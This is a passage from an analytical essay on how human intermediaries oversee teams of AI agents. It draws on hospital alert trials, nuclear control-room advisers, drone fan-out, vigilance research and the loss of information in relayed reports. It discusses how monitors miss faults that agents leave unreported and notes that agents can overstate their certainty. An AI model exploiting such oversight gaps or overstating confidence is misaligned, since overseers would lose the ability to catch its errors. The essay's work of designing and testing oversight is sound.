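Two large randomised trials have since tested direct alerts. The SCREEN trial (Arabi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a sepsis alert to 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia in random order. According to Critical Care Reviews, nurses and doctors on the ward saw the alert when a patient showed at least two of three warning signs, which covered breathing, blood pressure and mental state. The alert included instructions for assessing the patient and calling for help. The risk of dying in hospital within 90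 days fell by 15%.

The other trial tested CONCERN, which uses human judgement in a different way. Nurses often notice that something is wrong before a patient's vital signs change, and they write comments in the record that colleagues rarely read. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* explains that CONCERN looks for signs of this worry in the record and shows them to the whole care team. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the trial, which Rossetti and colleagues published in 2025, covered 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions. In units with the system, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, a difference of one death for every 250 admissions.

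Kollef, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, followed 571 patients at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis. A separate rapid response team received alerts for half of the patients, while alerts for the rest stayed hidden. Transfers to intensive care were almost identical (17.8% and 18.2%), and deaths did not fall, though patients with alerts had slightly shorter stays. According to the review *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, an earlier trial there had sent the alerts to the ward's nurse manager, also without improving outcomes.

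The 2014 trial was too small to rule out a benefit like Kaiser's. If 20.4% of patients would normally die, a trial needs roughly 4,400 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a 16% relative reduction in deaths.

| System | Who receives the alert first | Basis of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis Watch | A rapid response nurse elsewhere in the hospital | Before and after | Compliance with guidelines doubled, according to Duke; no published result on deaths by January 2024 |
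| Advance Alert Monitor | A remote nurse | Staggered start, mostly not random | Risk of death 16% lower |
| Barnes-Jewish trial | The rapid response team | Random assignment | No reduction in deaths |
| COMPOSER | The patient's own nurse | Before and after | Deaths 17% below forecast |
| TREWS | Treating clinicians | Alerts confirmed quickly or not | Risk of death 19% lower |
| SCREEN | Ward nurses and doctors | Staggered start in random order | Risk of death 15% lower |
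| CONCERN | The care team | Random assignment | 0.55% died, against 0.95% |

The results of the Advance Alert Monitor and SCREEN are almost the same size. They come from different patients and alerts, so they can't show that Kaiser's remote nurses were unnecessary. But they show that hospitals can achieve a reduction of about this size without an intermediary, and the two trials with the strongest designs both tested direct alerts.

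### Several changes at once

None of these studies isolates the effect of the intermediary. Kaiser introduced a model, remote nurses and a standard procedure together, and each hospital in the program also had rapid response nurses on duty day and night with no patients of their own. Having a free nurse available at any hour might save lives no matter who spots the problem. Kaiser attributes the improvement to workflow and close collaboration as well as to the software. Sepsis Watch also came with training sessions, weekly reports and an oversight committee.

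Direct alerts also come with other changes. At Stanford, the alert described in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* goes to the patient's nurse and physician together, with instructions to meet and work through a checklist. A good result could be due to the meeting rather than to alerting them directly.

A fair test would vary only whether the alert passes through an intermediary, and keep the model, procedure and number of staff the same. Kaiser came close to running such a test by accident. At two pilot hospitals, ward clinicians could see the scores on a dashboard that updated every six hours. At the other 19, Kaiser hid the scores from ward clinicians, updated them hourly and added the remote nurses. Escobar left the pilot hospitals out of the main analysis because their procedures were different, and two hospitals would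 have been too few for a reliable comparison anyway.

*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a review from January 2026, found that the published studies varied too much in their designs and outcomes to pool. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a recent study from Korea, cites a Cochrane review that found no consistent benefit to patients from combining a warning score with a response team.

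The best argument for using nurses as intermediaries at Duke is that staff there had ignored most of the alerts sent to them directly. COMPOSER avoided this problem without an intermediary by raising few alerts and spreading them over many people. Each nurse received fewer than two COMPOSER alerts a month, and staff closed only about 6% without giving a response. A firm can't spread flags so thinly if only a few people use its agents' work. Without an intermediary, each of those people would receive a flag every few minutes, so the role is more likely to be worth the cost.

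### An engineer in the control room

The role has a longer history in nuclear power stations, where regulators have in one case retreated from it. Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened and failed to close, and the reactor began losing cooling water. A light on the control panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators assumed it was shut. Because of a misleading reading on another instrument, they also thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. More than two hours passed before a supervisor who had just arrived suspected the valve and had it blocked off, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

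The operators had plenty of information but misunderstood it, so the detection chain failed at its second step. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, decided each shift needed somebody who could interpret an unfamiliar emergency. From January 1980 it required plants to have a "shift technical advisor" on duty.

In its *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements* (1980), the NRC asked that the adviser have a degree in engineering or science, or the equivalent, and training in how the plant behaves during accidents. The adviser would counsel the shift supervisor but not take command, and the NRC wanted the adviser to be independent of the commercial side of running the plant. In quiet periods, advisers were to study operating experience, including problems at other plants. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months before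 Three Mile Island, but the lesson had not reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

The role was difficult to fit into the control room. Many advisers were young graduates who had never run a plant. The operators had years of experience, often from the navy, and held licences that the advisers usually lacked. They had little reason to defer to the advisers, and the supervisor was free to ignore the advice. Some plants kept an adviser on call for 24 hours at a time, within ten minutes of the control room. An adviser who arrived ten minutes into an emergency would have to ask staff who were busy handling it what had happened.

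The NRC had always intended the post as a stopgap until supervisors had better qualifications and control rooms were easier to read. In 1985, its *Policy Statement on Engineering Expertise on Shift* let plants either keep a separate adviser or combine the job with that of a licensed senior operator, such as the shift supervisor, who had the necessary engineering education. The NRC preferred the combined post because the person with the engineering knowledge would then be someone who knew the plant and whose orders the operators already followed.

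The merger had a drawback, because a supervisor directing the response to an emergency can't also stand back and question it. At Three Mile Island, the person who suspected the valve was a newcomer who hadn't spent two hours believing it was shut. We can't tell from safety records which arrangement was better, because American plants introduced advisers at about the same time as they improved their simulators, rewrote their emergency procedures and modified their control rooms. The adviser's effect is therefore as hard to isolate as the remote nurse's.

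The NRC began with an intermediary and came to prefer direct oversight by better-trained people. A firm could do the same with AI agents by teaching the staff who use them how agents fail. That is harder than training a reactor's small, stable crew when the agents have many users or the users change often.

### The right to an answer

The nurses at Duke had no more power to give orders than the shift technical advisers did, yet doctors generally took their calls. One reason is that managers prepared the doctors. In the four weeks before the launch, the project team spent nearly 12 hours a week building relationships between the nurses and doctors, and the emergency department's medical director told doctors when to expect the first calls.

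Another reason is that the procedure required the doctor to make a decision, which put the nurse in a much stronger position than an adviser whose warning needs no reply. The nurse could move a patient off the initial list only after speaking to the doctor, who could disagree but had to say whether the patient needed treatment for sepsis. Similarly, a call from Kaiser's remote nurses started a structured assessment, and the nurses checked afterwards that the hospital had followed the procedure.

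How much authority an intermediary over AI agents should have depends on how often they are wrong. In the invented example of the 20-agent team, an intermediary who could correct faults without going through the principal could raise the share corrected from 18% to 30%, because no faults would be missed through failures in reporting or in the principal's response. But the intermediary also wrongly suspects about ten sound actions a day, compared with 1.2 real faults, so changing everything they suspected would probably do more harm than good.

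Letting the intermediary pause an action until the principal or a user decides is a reasonable middle course. It prevents irreversible damage while the question is open and gives the principal a reason to answer. If this raised the share acted on from 75% to 95%, the team in the example would correct about 23% of faults. It would also have roughly 11 pauses a day, ten of them unnecessary. That is tolerable for a newsletter, but less so for agents answering customers who are waiting. An infection or an overheating reactor can't be paused, so overseeing agents may be easier in this respect.

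### A trial with planted faults

Researchers can test whether an intermediary helps more easily with agents than with patients, because they can plant faults and know how many there are to find. They could recruit firms whose agent teams do similar work, such as invoicing, and randomly assign each team to direct oversight, an intermediary or monitoring software. Nobody seems to have run such a trial.

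All three arrangements would need the same budget. If an intermediary works 20 hours a week, the users in the direct group should get 20 paid hours a week for checking, and the software group should spend the same amount on its monitor and on people to read the flags. Otherwise, as with the hospitals, researchers could not separate the effect of the role from the effect of extra staff.

The planted faults should include some that automatic checks can catch and some that take knowledge of the firm to catch, such as an invoice that ignores a discount agreed by telephone. The researchers would record how far each fault got along the detection chain. If everyone missed a fault, they would remove it before it reached a customer. They should also count the sound actions that overseers delayed or changed, and keep the planted faults rare enough that people don't start hunting for them.

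The trial might need only about 100 teams in all. Suppose direct oversight corrects 8% of faults and an intermediary corrects 18%, as in the invented example. If the faults were independent, about 175 planted faults in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But faults in one team share the same overseer, so one unusually good or careless intermediary could distort the result. With ten faults per team and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, each group would need about 33 teams. Researchers could reduce the number of teams by replaying the same day's work under each arrangement.

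A fourth group could test the suspicion about reminders at Duke. Its intermediaries would pick actions at random and raise them with users, without examining them. If users then caught nearly as many faults as they did with a real intermediary, the benefit would come from keeping people alert, which a firm could do much more cheaply.

A company with one agent team could run a smaller version by tossing a coin each week to decide whether the intermediary or the users check for faults. At ten planted faults a week, it would take about 35 weeks to reach 175 for each arrangement. The result would apply only to that intermediary and those users. Users used to relying on the intermediary might also check less well in their own weeks than they would if the job were always theirs.

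## How many agents one person can watch

A trial of this kind would also have to set how many agents each intermediary watches, because someone who catches most of the faults in a team of five may catch few in a team of 50. SaaStr's rule of thumb for daily management time implies a limit of 16 to 48 agents for a person who does nothing else in an eight-hour day. Research on robots, drones and hospital monitors gives better estimates, but much of it measures how many requests for help a person can answer, and looking for faults that no agent reports takes additional time.

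### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots or agents that one person can keep working properly at once. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003) derives fan-out from two quantities. "Neglect time" is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. "Interaction effort" is roughly the time a person needs to get it working properly again.

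Suppose an agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention. Each cycle lasts 24 minutes, so the agent takes up one-sixth of the person's time, and the person can handle six such agents:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction effort + 1 = 20 ÷ 4 + 1 = 6

The 1 is the agent receiving attention while the other five run.

Olsen and Goodrich knew that the formula leaves things out. Interaction effort tends to rise with the number of robots, because the person has to remember what each one was doing. Slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, though the robot gets no more work done. Users who don't trust a robot step in sooner than they need to, which shortens its neglect time.

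A more serious problem for oversight is that a robot moving quickly towards its target looks effective even if it is heading into a dead end and will have to turn back. Similarly, an agent that fills in a spreadsheet from an outdated file appears to need no attention. A firm that calculates fan-out from how often its agents stop and ask will therefore overestimate how many agents one person can oversee.

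### Why queues grow

The formula also assumes that each agent needs help at the moment the person becomes free. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected it for drones by adding the time a vehicle waits for attention:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With a wait of 2 minutes per request, the answer falls from 6 to 20 ÷ (4 + 2) + 1, or about 4.

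Waits get much longer as the person gets busier, because requests arrive irregularly. Someone who is busy half the time can use the gaps to catch up after several requests arrive together. Someone who is busy 90% of the time has few gaps, so a cluster of requests at ten o'clock can still be causing delays at eleven.

Queueing theory gives a simple formula for one person who takes requests in order, if the requests arrive at random and the time each one takes also varies randomly around an average:

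average time to resolution = average handling time ÷ (1 − load)

Load is the share of time the person is busy. If requests take 4 minutes of work on average, the average time to resolution is 8 minutes at 50% load, 20 minutes at 80% and 40 minutes at 90%. Going from 50% to 90% load means the person does 80% more work, but the average request takes five times as long to resolve. Delays are shorter if requests vary less in length. If every request took exactly 4 minutes of work, the average time to resolution at 90% load would be 22 minutes.

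This formula assumes an endless supply of requests, but an agent that is waiting for an answer doesn't send any more. The calculation in the table allows for this. It assumes that agents run for an average of 20 minutes, then stop until a person has given them an average of 4 minutes' attention.

| Agents | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait before the person attends | Average number of agents running |
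|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 2.6 minutes | 3.0 |
| 6 | 81% | 5.7 minutes | 4.0 |
| 10 | 98% | 17 minutes | 4.9 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 56 minutes | 5.0 |

Increasing the team from 6 agents to 20 raises the average number of running agents by only one, and each request then waits almost an hour. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In this example, a fifth agent would push the operator slightly over 70%.

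The table applies only to agents that stop when they need help. If agents carry on without an answer, no queue forms, but unchecked work builds up.

### Drones in trouble that nobody noticed

Cummings and Mitchell tested their correction on 12 people, most of whom had flying experience. Each person supervised four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences, in two half-hour sessions. One session had 7 unexpected events that required a change of plan, and the other had 13.

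Drones spent an average of only 35 seconds waiting because the operator was busy with another one, but 264 seconds waiting because the operator hadn't noticed that they needed anything. An operator might forget to fire on a target and leave the drone circling, or let it fly into a dangerous area. Such lapses made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including all the delays lowered the estimated number of drones one person could control by 36% to 67%, depending on the planning software.

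One version of the software highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to spread the work out. Operators using this version concentrated so hard on improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. In the most automated version, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. This version did best, but unnoticed problems still reduced the estimate by 36%.

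Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain. The general pattern should still concern intermediaries who also improve the agents they watch, such as Lerutte at SaaStr, who can spend most of a day building. The drone operators could see every vehicle on a map, whereas an intermediary may have to read a long log to discover that an agent has gone wrong.

### Watching heart monitors

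Many hospitals have technicians who watch the heart rhythms of patients elsewhere in the building and alert the ward when something is wrong. Their job is closer to an intermediary's than flying drones is, because they only watch and report.

Segall and colleagues (2015), in *Patient load effects on response time to critical arrhythmias in cardiac telemetry*, randomly assigned 42 technicians and nurses to watch 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients for four hours. The screens showed real recordings and a simulated patient who went into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping blood. Participants also documented events and made phone calls, as they would in the real job. The more patients they had, the longer they took to report the emergency. They failed to report it within 20 seconds significantly more often with 48 patients than with any smaller number.

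The experiment doesn't establish that 40 patients is safe. Each group had only eight or nine people, too few to rule out smaller differences between the other loads. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, cites a study in which responsibility for more than 40 patients caused significant delays. It also warns that looking at several screens at once can be mesmerising.

Medical Xpress (2016) describes a large monitoring centre that sent 61 nursing units 410,534 notifications about 99,048 patients. Among the patients who needed an emergency team, 979 had a change in heart rhythm or rate in the hour before. The centre's technicians detected and correctly reported 772 of these changes, or 79%. The hospital could count the other 207 only because the patients' condition led someone to call the emergency team. An agent's mistake in a forecast may never lead to an event that reveals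 it.

The workload of the person receiving the warning also matters. Segall, Joines and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Remote Cardiac Monitoring System Design on Response Time*, simulated dangerous heart rhythms in six units at three hospitals. Responses were slower when nurses felt busier. They were faster in systems where another person relayed the technician's warning to the nurse than in those where the technician contacted the nurse directly. Perhaps the relay let the technician go back to the screens while someone else found a free nurse. However, the systems also differed in other ways, and the researchers could not fully separate the effects.

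These patient numbers are little help in estimating how many agents one person can watch. A trained technician can recognise ventricular fibrillation almost at a glance, and the dangerous rhythms are well known. Agents' faults are more varied and usually take longer to recognise. As with patients, performance probably declines as one person watches more agents, even if watching them is that person's only job.

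### Why people stop noticing

People also miss things when little is happening, so a lighter load doesn't prevent every miss. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in regular steps, and to report the occasional jump of twice the usual distance. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

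Rare faults are also easier to miss. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening baggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In the invented 20-agent example, 4 of 400 actions are seriously wrong, which is also 1%. Checking an action takes more thought than finding a tool in a picture, so the effect may differ in size. Still, a person who has just read 90 sound actions probably expects the next one to be sound too.

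Automation bias is the tendency to rely on what a machine reports, or fails to report, instead of looking for other evidence. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simple flight simulation a computer aid that usually alerted them to important events. When the aid missed an event that their instruments showed, these participants responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for participants without the aid.

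Because of automation bias, an intermediary may accept an agent's confident summary without opening the file it describes, or may not check at all when a monitor raises no flags. They are unlikely to notice this, just as participants in the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues stayed confident when they missed defects. Over time, the approval fatigue and loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues describe may make this worse.

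### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

Driverless taxis have some of the highest ratios of machines to people. Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, disclosed that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one assistant for about 43 cars. The fleet gave more than 400,000 rides a week, which is about 34 rides for each hour an assistant was on duty.

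When a car's software can't determine what to do, it requests help from an assistant, who gives advice but doesn't drive. Nobody outside the company can calculate how many cars one assistant can handle, because that requires knowing how often the cars request help. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies in February how often their assistants intervene, and none disclosed it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

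When any free assistant can answer any car, a cluster of requests spreads across the whole group, whereas a lone intermediary has to handle them all. Suppose 70 people share one queue of 4-minute requests and are busy 90% of the time. The average wait is around ten seconds, compared with 36 minutes for one person at the same load. Even two people sharing a queue would cut the average time to resolution from 40 minutes to 21. But each of them would need to understand both sets of agents, which is harder when one set sends invoices and the other writes newsletters than it is with identical cars.

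Waymo's ratio covers only requests from cars, and a car that misjudges a situation without detecting the error doesn't send a request. The company has to find such mistakes in other ways, such as from recordings or passenger reports. An intermediary overseeing AI agents often has to answer requests and also look for mistakes the agents haven't reported, and answering requests leaves less time to look.

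In the invented 20-agent team, the intermediary examined 200 actions in an eight-hour day, or one every 2.4 minutes, with no time for anything else. If each agent also asks for help four times a day, and each request takes 4 minutes, the 80 requests take up 320 minutes. In the remaining 160 minutes, the intermediary can examine about 67 actions, or 17% of the total. If the other steps of the detection chain stay the same, the share of faults corrected falls from 18% to 6%.

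This is lower than the 8% that the principal corrected alone, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because a principal without an intermediary would also have to answer the 80 requests or leave the agents waiting. Some requests would probably also reveal faults. Still, an intermediary can answer every request on time while doing little to find the faults that nobody asks about.

### What happens with AI agents

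*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's study of its own workforce, reports that the ratio of agent hours to employee hours was 6 to 1 across the company in August 2026 and 19 to 1 in the research organisation. The ratio measures how much agent work employees start, and they may not be able to oversee all of it.

Agents spent about 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person. This is similar to the last row of the queue table, where each of 20 agents spends three-quarters of its time waiting for the person or receiving attention. The causes may differ, though, since an agent also waits when its user is in a meeting. Hochstein points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026) that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs much less than an idle car, so a firm can let agents wait if nobody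 needs the result soon.

The amount of output is a bigger problem. According to Hochstein, a marketing employee would need 12 hours to read everything their agents produced in a week. Legal and policy staff would need 26 hours, finance staff 43, and engineering and research staff 424. These estimates assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute and include no time for checking anything. Reading the output of one engineer's agents would take more than ten people working 40 hours a week.

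Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of employees' interactive sessions devoted to "meta-work", such as monitoring agents or writing instructions for teams of them, rose from 10% to 22%. Infrastructure staff had the highest share, at 29%, though these shares of sessions don't translate directly into hours.

Agents also make the queue harder to manage because they are bad at showing which requests are urgent. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help in the same tone whether they need a juice box opened or are bleeding from a cut finger. Hochstein attributes this to agents lacking a good model of what the person is doing and when to interrupt.

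The study shows no clear sign that code quality has suffered. According to the Korean summary, people deleted or reversed code written by agents at about the same rate as code written by humans. However, this rate counts only code that somebody decided to remove, so it could stay the same or even fall if overloaded employees miss more faults.

Experiments on supervising several agents at once have used much smaller teams. *ParallelPilot* (2026) tested a tool that helps programmers coordinate and monitor agents working in parallel. Participants, most of whom had little experience of this kind of work, used an average of 3.25 agents at a time with the tool, about one more than without it. They completed more tasks in less time and expected to be comfortable supervising one or two more agents in future. But their ratings of how well they could redirect an agent hardly changed, and completing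 more tasks doesn't mean they caught more faults per task.

Other research has mostly covered short tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* drew on 17 developers, 12 of them at one company, who gave agents fairly small jobs, so they could review the work afterwards instead of watching it in progress. None of this research shows what happens to someone who watches 20 agents for a month.

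A larger survey suggests that overseeing AI tools is tiring. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 full-time workers in the United States. Workers whose AI tools required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort and 12% more mental fatigue than those whose tools required little. Reported productivity rose with the use of up to three tools and fell with four or more.

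All of these figures are self-reported, and the survey shows only correlations. People with demanding jobs may use more tools and also be more tired for other reasons. A tool is also not the same as an agent, so the result does not mean three agents is the limit.

### Demands from both sides

People add to an intermediary's load as well as agents. Robert Kahn and colleagues, in *Organizational Stress* (1964), described "role overload", which occurs when people make demands that are each reasonable but together take more time than a worker has. They found that jobs that involve people outside one's own group tend to bring more conflicting demands. An intermediary might have a sales team that wants its agents running by noon, a finance team that wants last month's invoices checked, and a principal who wants a report on both.

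Marrone, Tesluk and Carson (2007) studied boundary spanning in consulting teams for *A Multilevel Investigation of Antecedents and Consequences of Team Member Boundary-Spanning Behavior*. Individuals who did more boundary spanning reported more role overload, but members of teams that did more of it overall reported less. One possible reason is that when several people deal with outsiders, none of them has to handle all the requests.

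This is an argument against sending everything through one person. A firm could let users answer routine questions from their own agents and send the intermediary only cases that affect several teams or involve a serious risk. The firm should also count the people an intermediary serves, since ten agents working for one department may be easier to oversee than ten working for five.

### Ways to reduce the load

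The simplest remedy is to limit how many agents one person oversees. A limit on requests and actions is more useful than a limit on agents, because two busy agents can need more attention than 20 quiet ones. Software could enforce this by letting an agent start a new task only when the intermediary's queue is short enough. The principal would have to accept the delay, and sales staff who can't start an agent may look for a way around the limit.

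Cutting unnecessary approvals saves time without slowing the work. In the 20-agent example, suppose the intermediary and the engineers write clearer instructions and automate the screening of routine permissions, so that each agent asks for help once a day instead of four times. Requests then take 80 minutes a day, which leaves the intermediary time to examine about 167 actions. The share of faults corrected rises from 6% to 15%. The benefit is smaller if some of the eliminated requests would have led the intermediary to stop a harmful action. Firms should therefore start by removing approvals for actions that people nearly always allow and can easily undo.

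The intermediary can also choose more carefully which actions to examine. Suppose that 80 of the team's 400 daily actions are hard to undo, such as payments or messages to customers, and that these 80 contain half of the serious faults. An intermediary who has time for only 67 actions and takes them all from this group will examine 42% of the faults, compared with 17% if they choose at random from all 400. But they will never learn whether the other 320 actions are as safe as they assumed. If they use 10 of the 67 checks on a random sample of those 320, they still examine about 37% of the faults and will eventually discover whether the assumption was wrong.

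Watching for shorter periods should reduce lapses of attention. In Mackworth's test, performance had already dropped by the second half-hour, so an intermediary might alternate short periods of checking with talking to users or investigating a fault. Agents can also work through the night, and keeping one person on duty at all hours takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and illness. A firm that can't afford this could hold risky actions until morning. At each handover between shifts, the person leaving may forget to mention an agent they had doubts about.

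Some of these remedies work against each other. Fewer requests give the intermediary more time to look for faults but fewer reasons to stay alert. Planted faults may help, because they give the intermediary something to find.

### Finding a safe ratio

A firm can make a first estimate by adding up the time each agent needs. In the example with one request per agent per day, the request takes 4 minutes, and each agent also performs 20 actions a day. If the principal wants someone to examine half of these, at 2.4 minutes each, that adds 24 minutes, for a total of 28. An intermediary who is busy for no more than 70% of an eight-hour day has 336 minutes, which is enough for 12 agents. If the principal wants only the riskiest fifth of the actions examined, each agent needs 13.6 minutes and the limit rises to 24 agents.

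How many agents one person can watch depends as much on the principal's tolerance for missed faults as on the intermediary's ability. Oversight of silent faults declines gradually as agents are added, with no number at which it suddenly fails. If the team doubles in size and the intermediary's time stays the same, the share of actions they can examine halves, though the queue may show no sign of a problem.

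The estimate doesn't account for how much worse people get at recognising faults as they take on more agents. An experiment could measure this by having each intermediary oversee 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents in random order, for two weeks at a time. The planted faults and the measurements could be the same as in the trial of the three arrangements, but researchers would also let the agents send their usual requests and record how long these waited.

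Two weeks at each team size would cover dull days as well as busy ones, which the four-hour and half-hour simulations could not. The principal should decide before the experiment what share of serious faults an intermediary has to catch. The safe ratio for that work is the largest number of agents per intermediary at which most intermediaries still catch that share. The firm would need to retest it when the agents or their tasks change.

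## What is lost when information passes through one person

The principal learns only what the intermediary reports. A day's work by 20 agents may reach the principal as half a page. The intermediary decides what to leave out and how sure to sound, and may even replace an agent's conclusion with a better one. The principal usually can't tell that this has happened. In the invented 20-agent example, a fifth of the faults the intermediary recognised never reached the principal in a form the principal could recognise. Research on how people relay information gives some idea of what is lost in practice.

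### Conclusions without their evidence

James March and Herbert Simon, in *Organizations* (1958), used the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when somebody draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. The next person treats it as a fact, although it may have been little better than a guess.

Suppose an intermediary opens 12 of the 300 invoices that the agents sent on Monday, finds nothing wrong and reports that invoicing is fine. The principal can't tell whether the report is based on 12 invoices or all 300. If one invoice in 20 was wrong, a random sample of 12 would still contain no faulty ones more than half the time.

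March and Simon pointed out that someone who receives a report without its evidence can do little to judge whether it is correct, and has to rely on their confidence in the person who wrote it. That person gains influence as a result. March and Simon thought organisations couldn't avoid this, since nobody could run a large one if every report came with all its evidence. An intermediary overseeing AI agents also has to leave evidence out, because otherwise they would only be forwarding the logs.

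Problems arise when the intermediary leaves out doubts that would have changed the principal's decision. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* points out that decision-makers have to guess how strong the evidence is unless experts tell them, and may guess wrong. Some experts don't state their uncertainty explicitly because they feel that doing so would convey more precision than they have. An intermediary might likewise avoid writing "I am 70% sure this total is wrong" because the 70% is a guess. But without some statement of confidence, the principal can't tell whether the intermediary has confirmed the error.

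### Doubts go missing first

*The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025) measured this loss in online experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Some participants listened to a one-minute forecast about an economic variable, then recorded a voice message passing it on. They earned more if their message moved listeners' beliefs about as far as the original did, so they had a reason to relay the forecast faithfully. Other participants heard either an original forecast or a relayed one and reported what they believed.

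The forecasts predicted either a rise or a fall, and they either came with signs of reliability, such as a confident speaker and good sources, or sounded doubtful. Relaying removed 34% of listeners' sensitivity to what the forecast predicted, but 91% of their sensitivity to how reliable it was. People who heard the originals changed their beliefs about twice as much after a reliable forecast as after an unreliable one. People who heard the relayed versions changed their beliefs by about the same amount after either, because relaying had made weak forecasts more credible and strong ones less so.

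Relaying a forecast removed about 70% of the information on its reliability and 30% of the prediction, even when the payment rewarded both kinds of information equally. The relayed messages were about half as long as the originals on average, but shortage of space doesn't explain the loss. Even among the longest tenth, which were about as long as the originals, fewer than 30% mentioned reliability. When Graeber and colleagues asked the speakers afterwards, they remembered how reliable the forecast had been and considered this as important to pass on as the prediction, but it hadn't come to mind while they were talking. A reminder on the recording screen to mention both eliminated the difference between the two losses.

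Much the same seems to happen among professionals, although a trained intermediary who writes reports every day should do better than these strangers, who had no stake in the forecasts they relayed. Graeber and colleagues cite a RAND review that found several qualifiers disappeared when officials turned the 2002 American intelligence estimate on Iraqi weapons into an executive summary. They also suggest that people rarely mention reliability because listeners rarely ask. In a large collection of everyday British conversations, people requesting information almost never asked how certain it was. A principal could do something about this simply by asking "how do you know?" each time.

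AI agents may be better than people at keeping qualifications. The agent that described Fermat's Last Theorem as proved "pending the independent re-check" included one that an excited person could easily have dropped. But one message is weak evidence of how often agents do this, and agents can also sound more certain than they should.

### What people tell their superiors

Intermediaries may also slant a report to suit the person who receives it. Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts tested this in three laboratory experiments, reported in *Information Filtration in Organizations* (1974). Participants played members of an organisation and chose which items to pass on from a set that varied in importance and favourability. O'Reilly and Roberts varied whether the receiver was the sender's superior, subordinate or peer, how much the sender trusted the receiver, and how much influence the receiver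 had over the sender.

Participants passed favourable information up to superiors more readily than unfavourable information, and were more open about bad news with colleagues of the same rank. Those who distrusted the superior filtered more, holding back unfavourable items even when these were important. Nobody's career was at stake in these experiments, so employees may filter more when theirs are.

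An intermediary who reports an agent's fault may also have to report their own mistake, because they may have written the instructions that the agent misread or approved the same kind of action the day before. They may deliberately leave things out to protect themselves, but they can also distort a report without bad faith. *Organizational Information Systems*, in a review of how messages change inside organisations, states that a modification may be "conscious or unconscious, well-intended or malicious".

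Manis, Cornell and Moore (1974), in *Transmission of Attitude-Relevant Information Through a Communication Chain*, found a milder distortion. Female college students summarised a speech about legalising marijuana for a discussion partner who seemed either to favour legalisation or to oppose it. Judges who read only the summaries thought that those written for supporters came from a more favourable speech. The bias was clearer when the students waited longer before summarising. An intermediary reporting to a principal known to be enthusiastic about agents may therefore give a more favourable account if they write up the week on Friday than if they make notes as things happen.

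### Crime forecasts for the Dutch police

The best evidence of what happens to an intermediary over several years comes from the Dutch police, who assigned a group of staff to explain an algorithm's crime forecasts to the people who decide where patrols go. Laboratory experiments last about an hour, so they can't show these long-term effects.

The fieldwork ran for 31 months, from October 2016 to April 2019, in a large Dutch city. *Hotspots and Blind Spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018) covers the first 23 months. *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021) gives the full account, which also appeared in 2022 as a journal article, *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*. Waardenburg spent 565 hours observing one police station's intelligence department of about 15 employees, and conducted 33 formal interviews with the people who built, explained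 and used the forecasts. She usually sat at the next desk and wrote down how the staff worked. Eventually she did some of the work herself and taught newcomers to use the system.

The police's own data scientists had built the Crime Anticipation System, or CAS. It divides the country into squares 125 metres wide and estimates the chance of burglary, car theft and similar crimes in each one. It does this with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, using three years of crime records and facts about the residents, such as their average age. A map shows the high-risk squares in colour for each four-hour block, but it doesn't include the reasons for the colours.

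Police managers had little interest in studying the map, so the job went to "intelligence officers", who had previously been back-office staff looking things up in police databases on request. One of them described the old department as a shelter for police officers with back problems or illnesses. The data scientists expected the intelligence officers to add local knowledge to the forecasts and didn't think they needed to understand the model.

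### From messenger to curator

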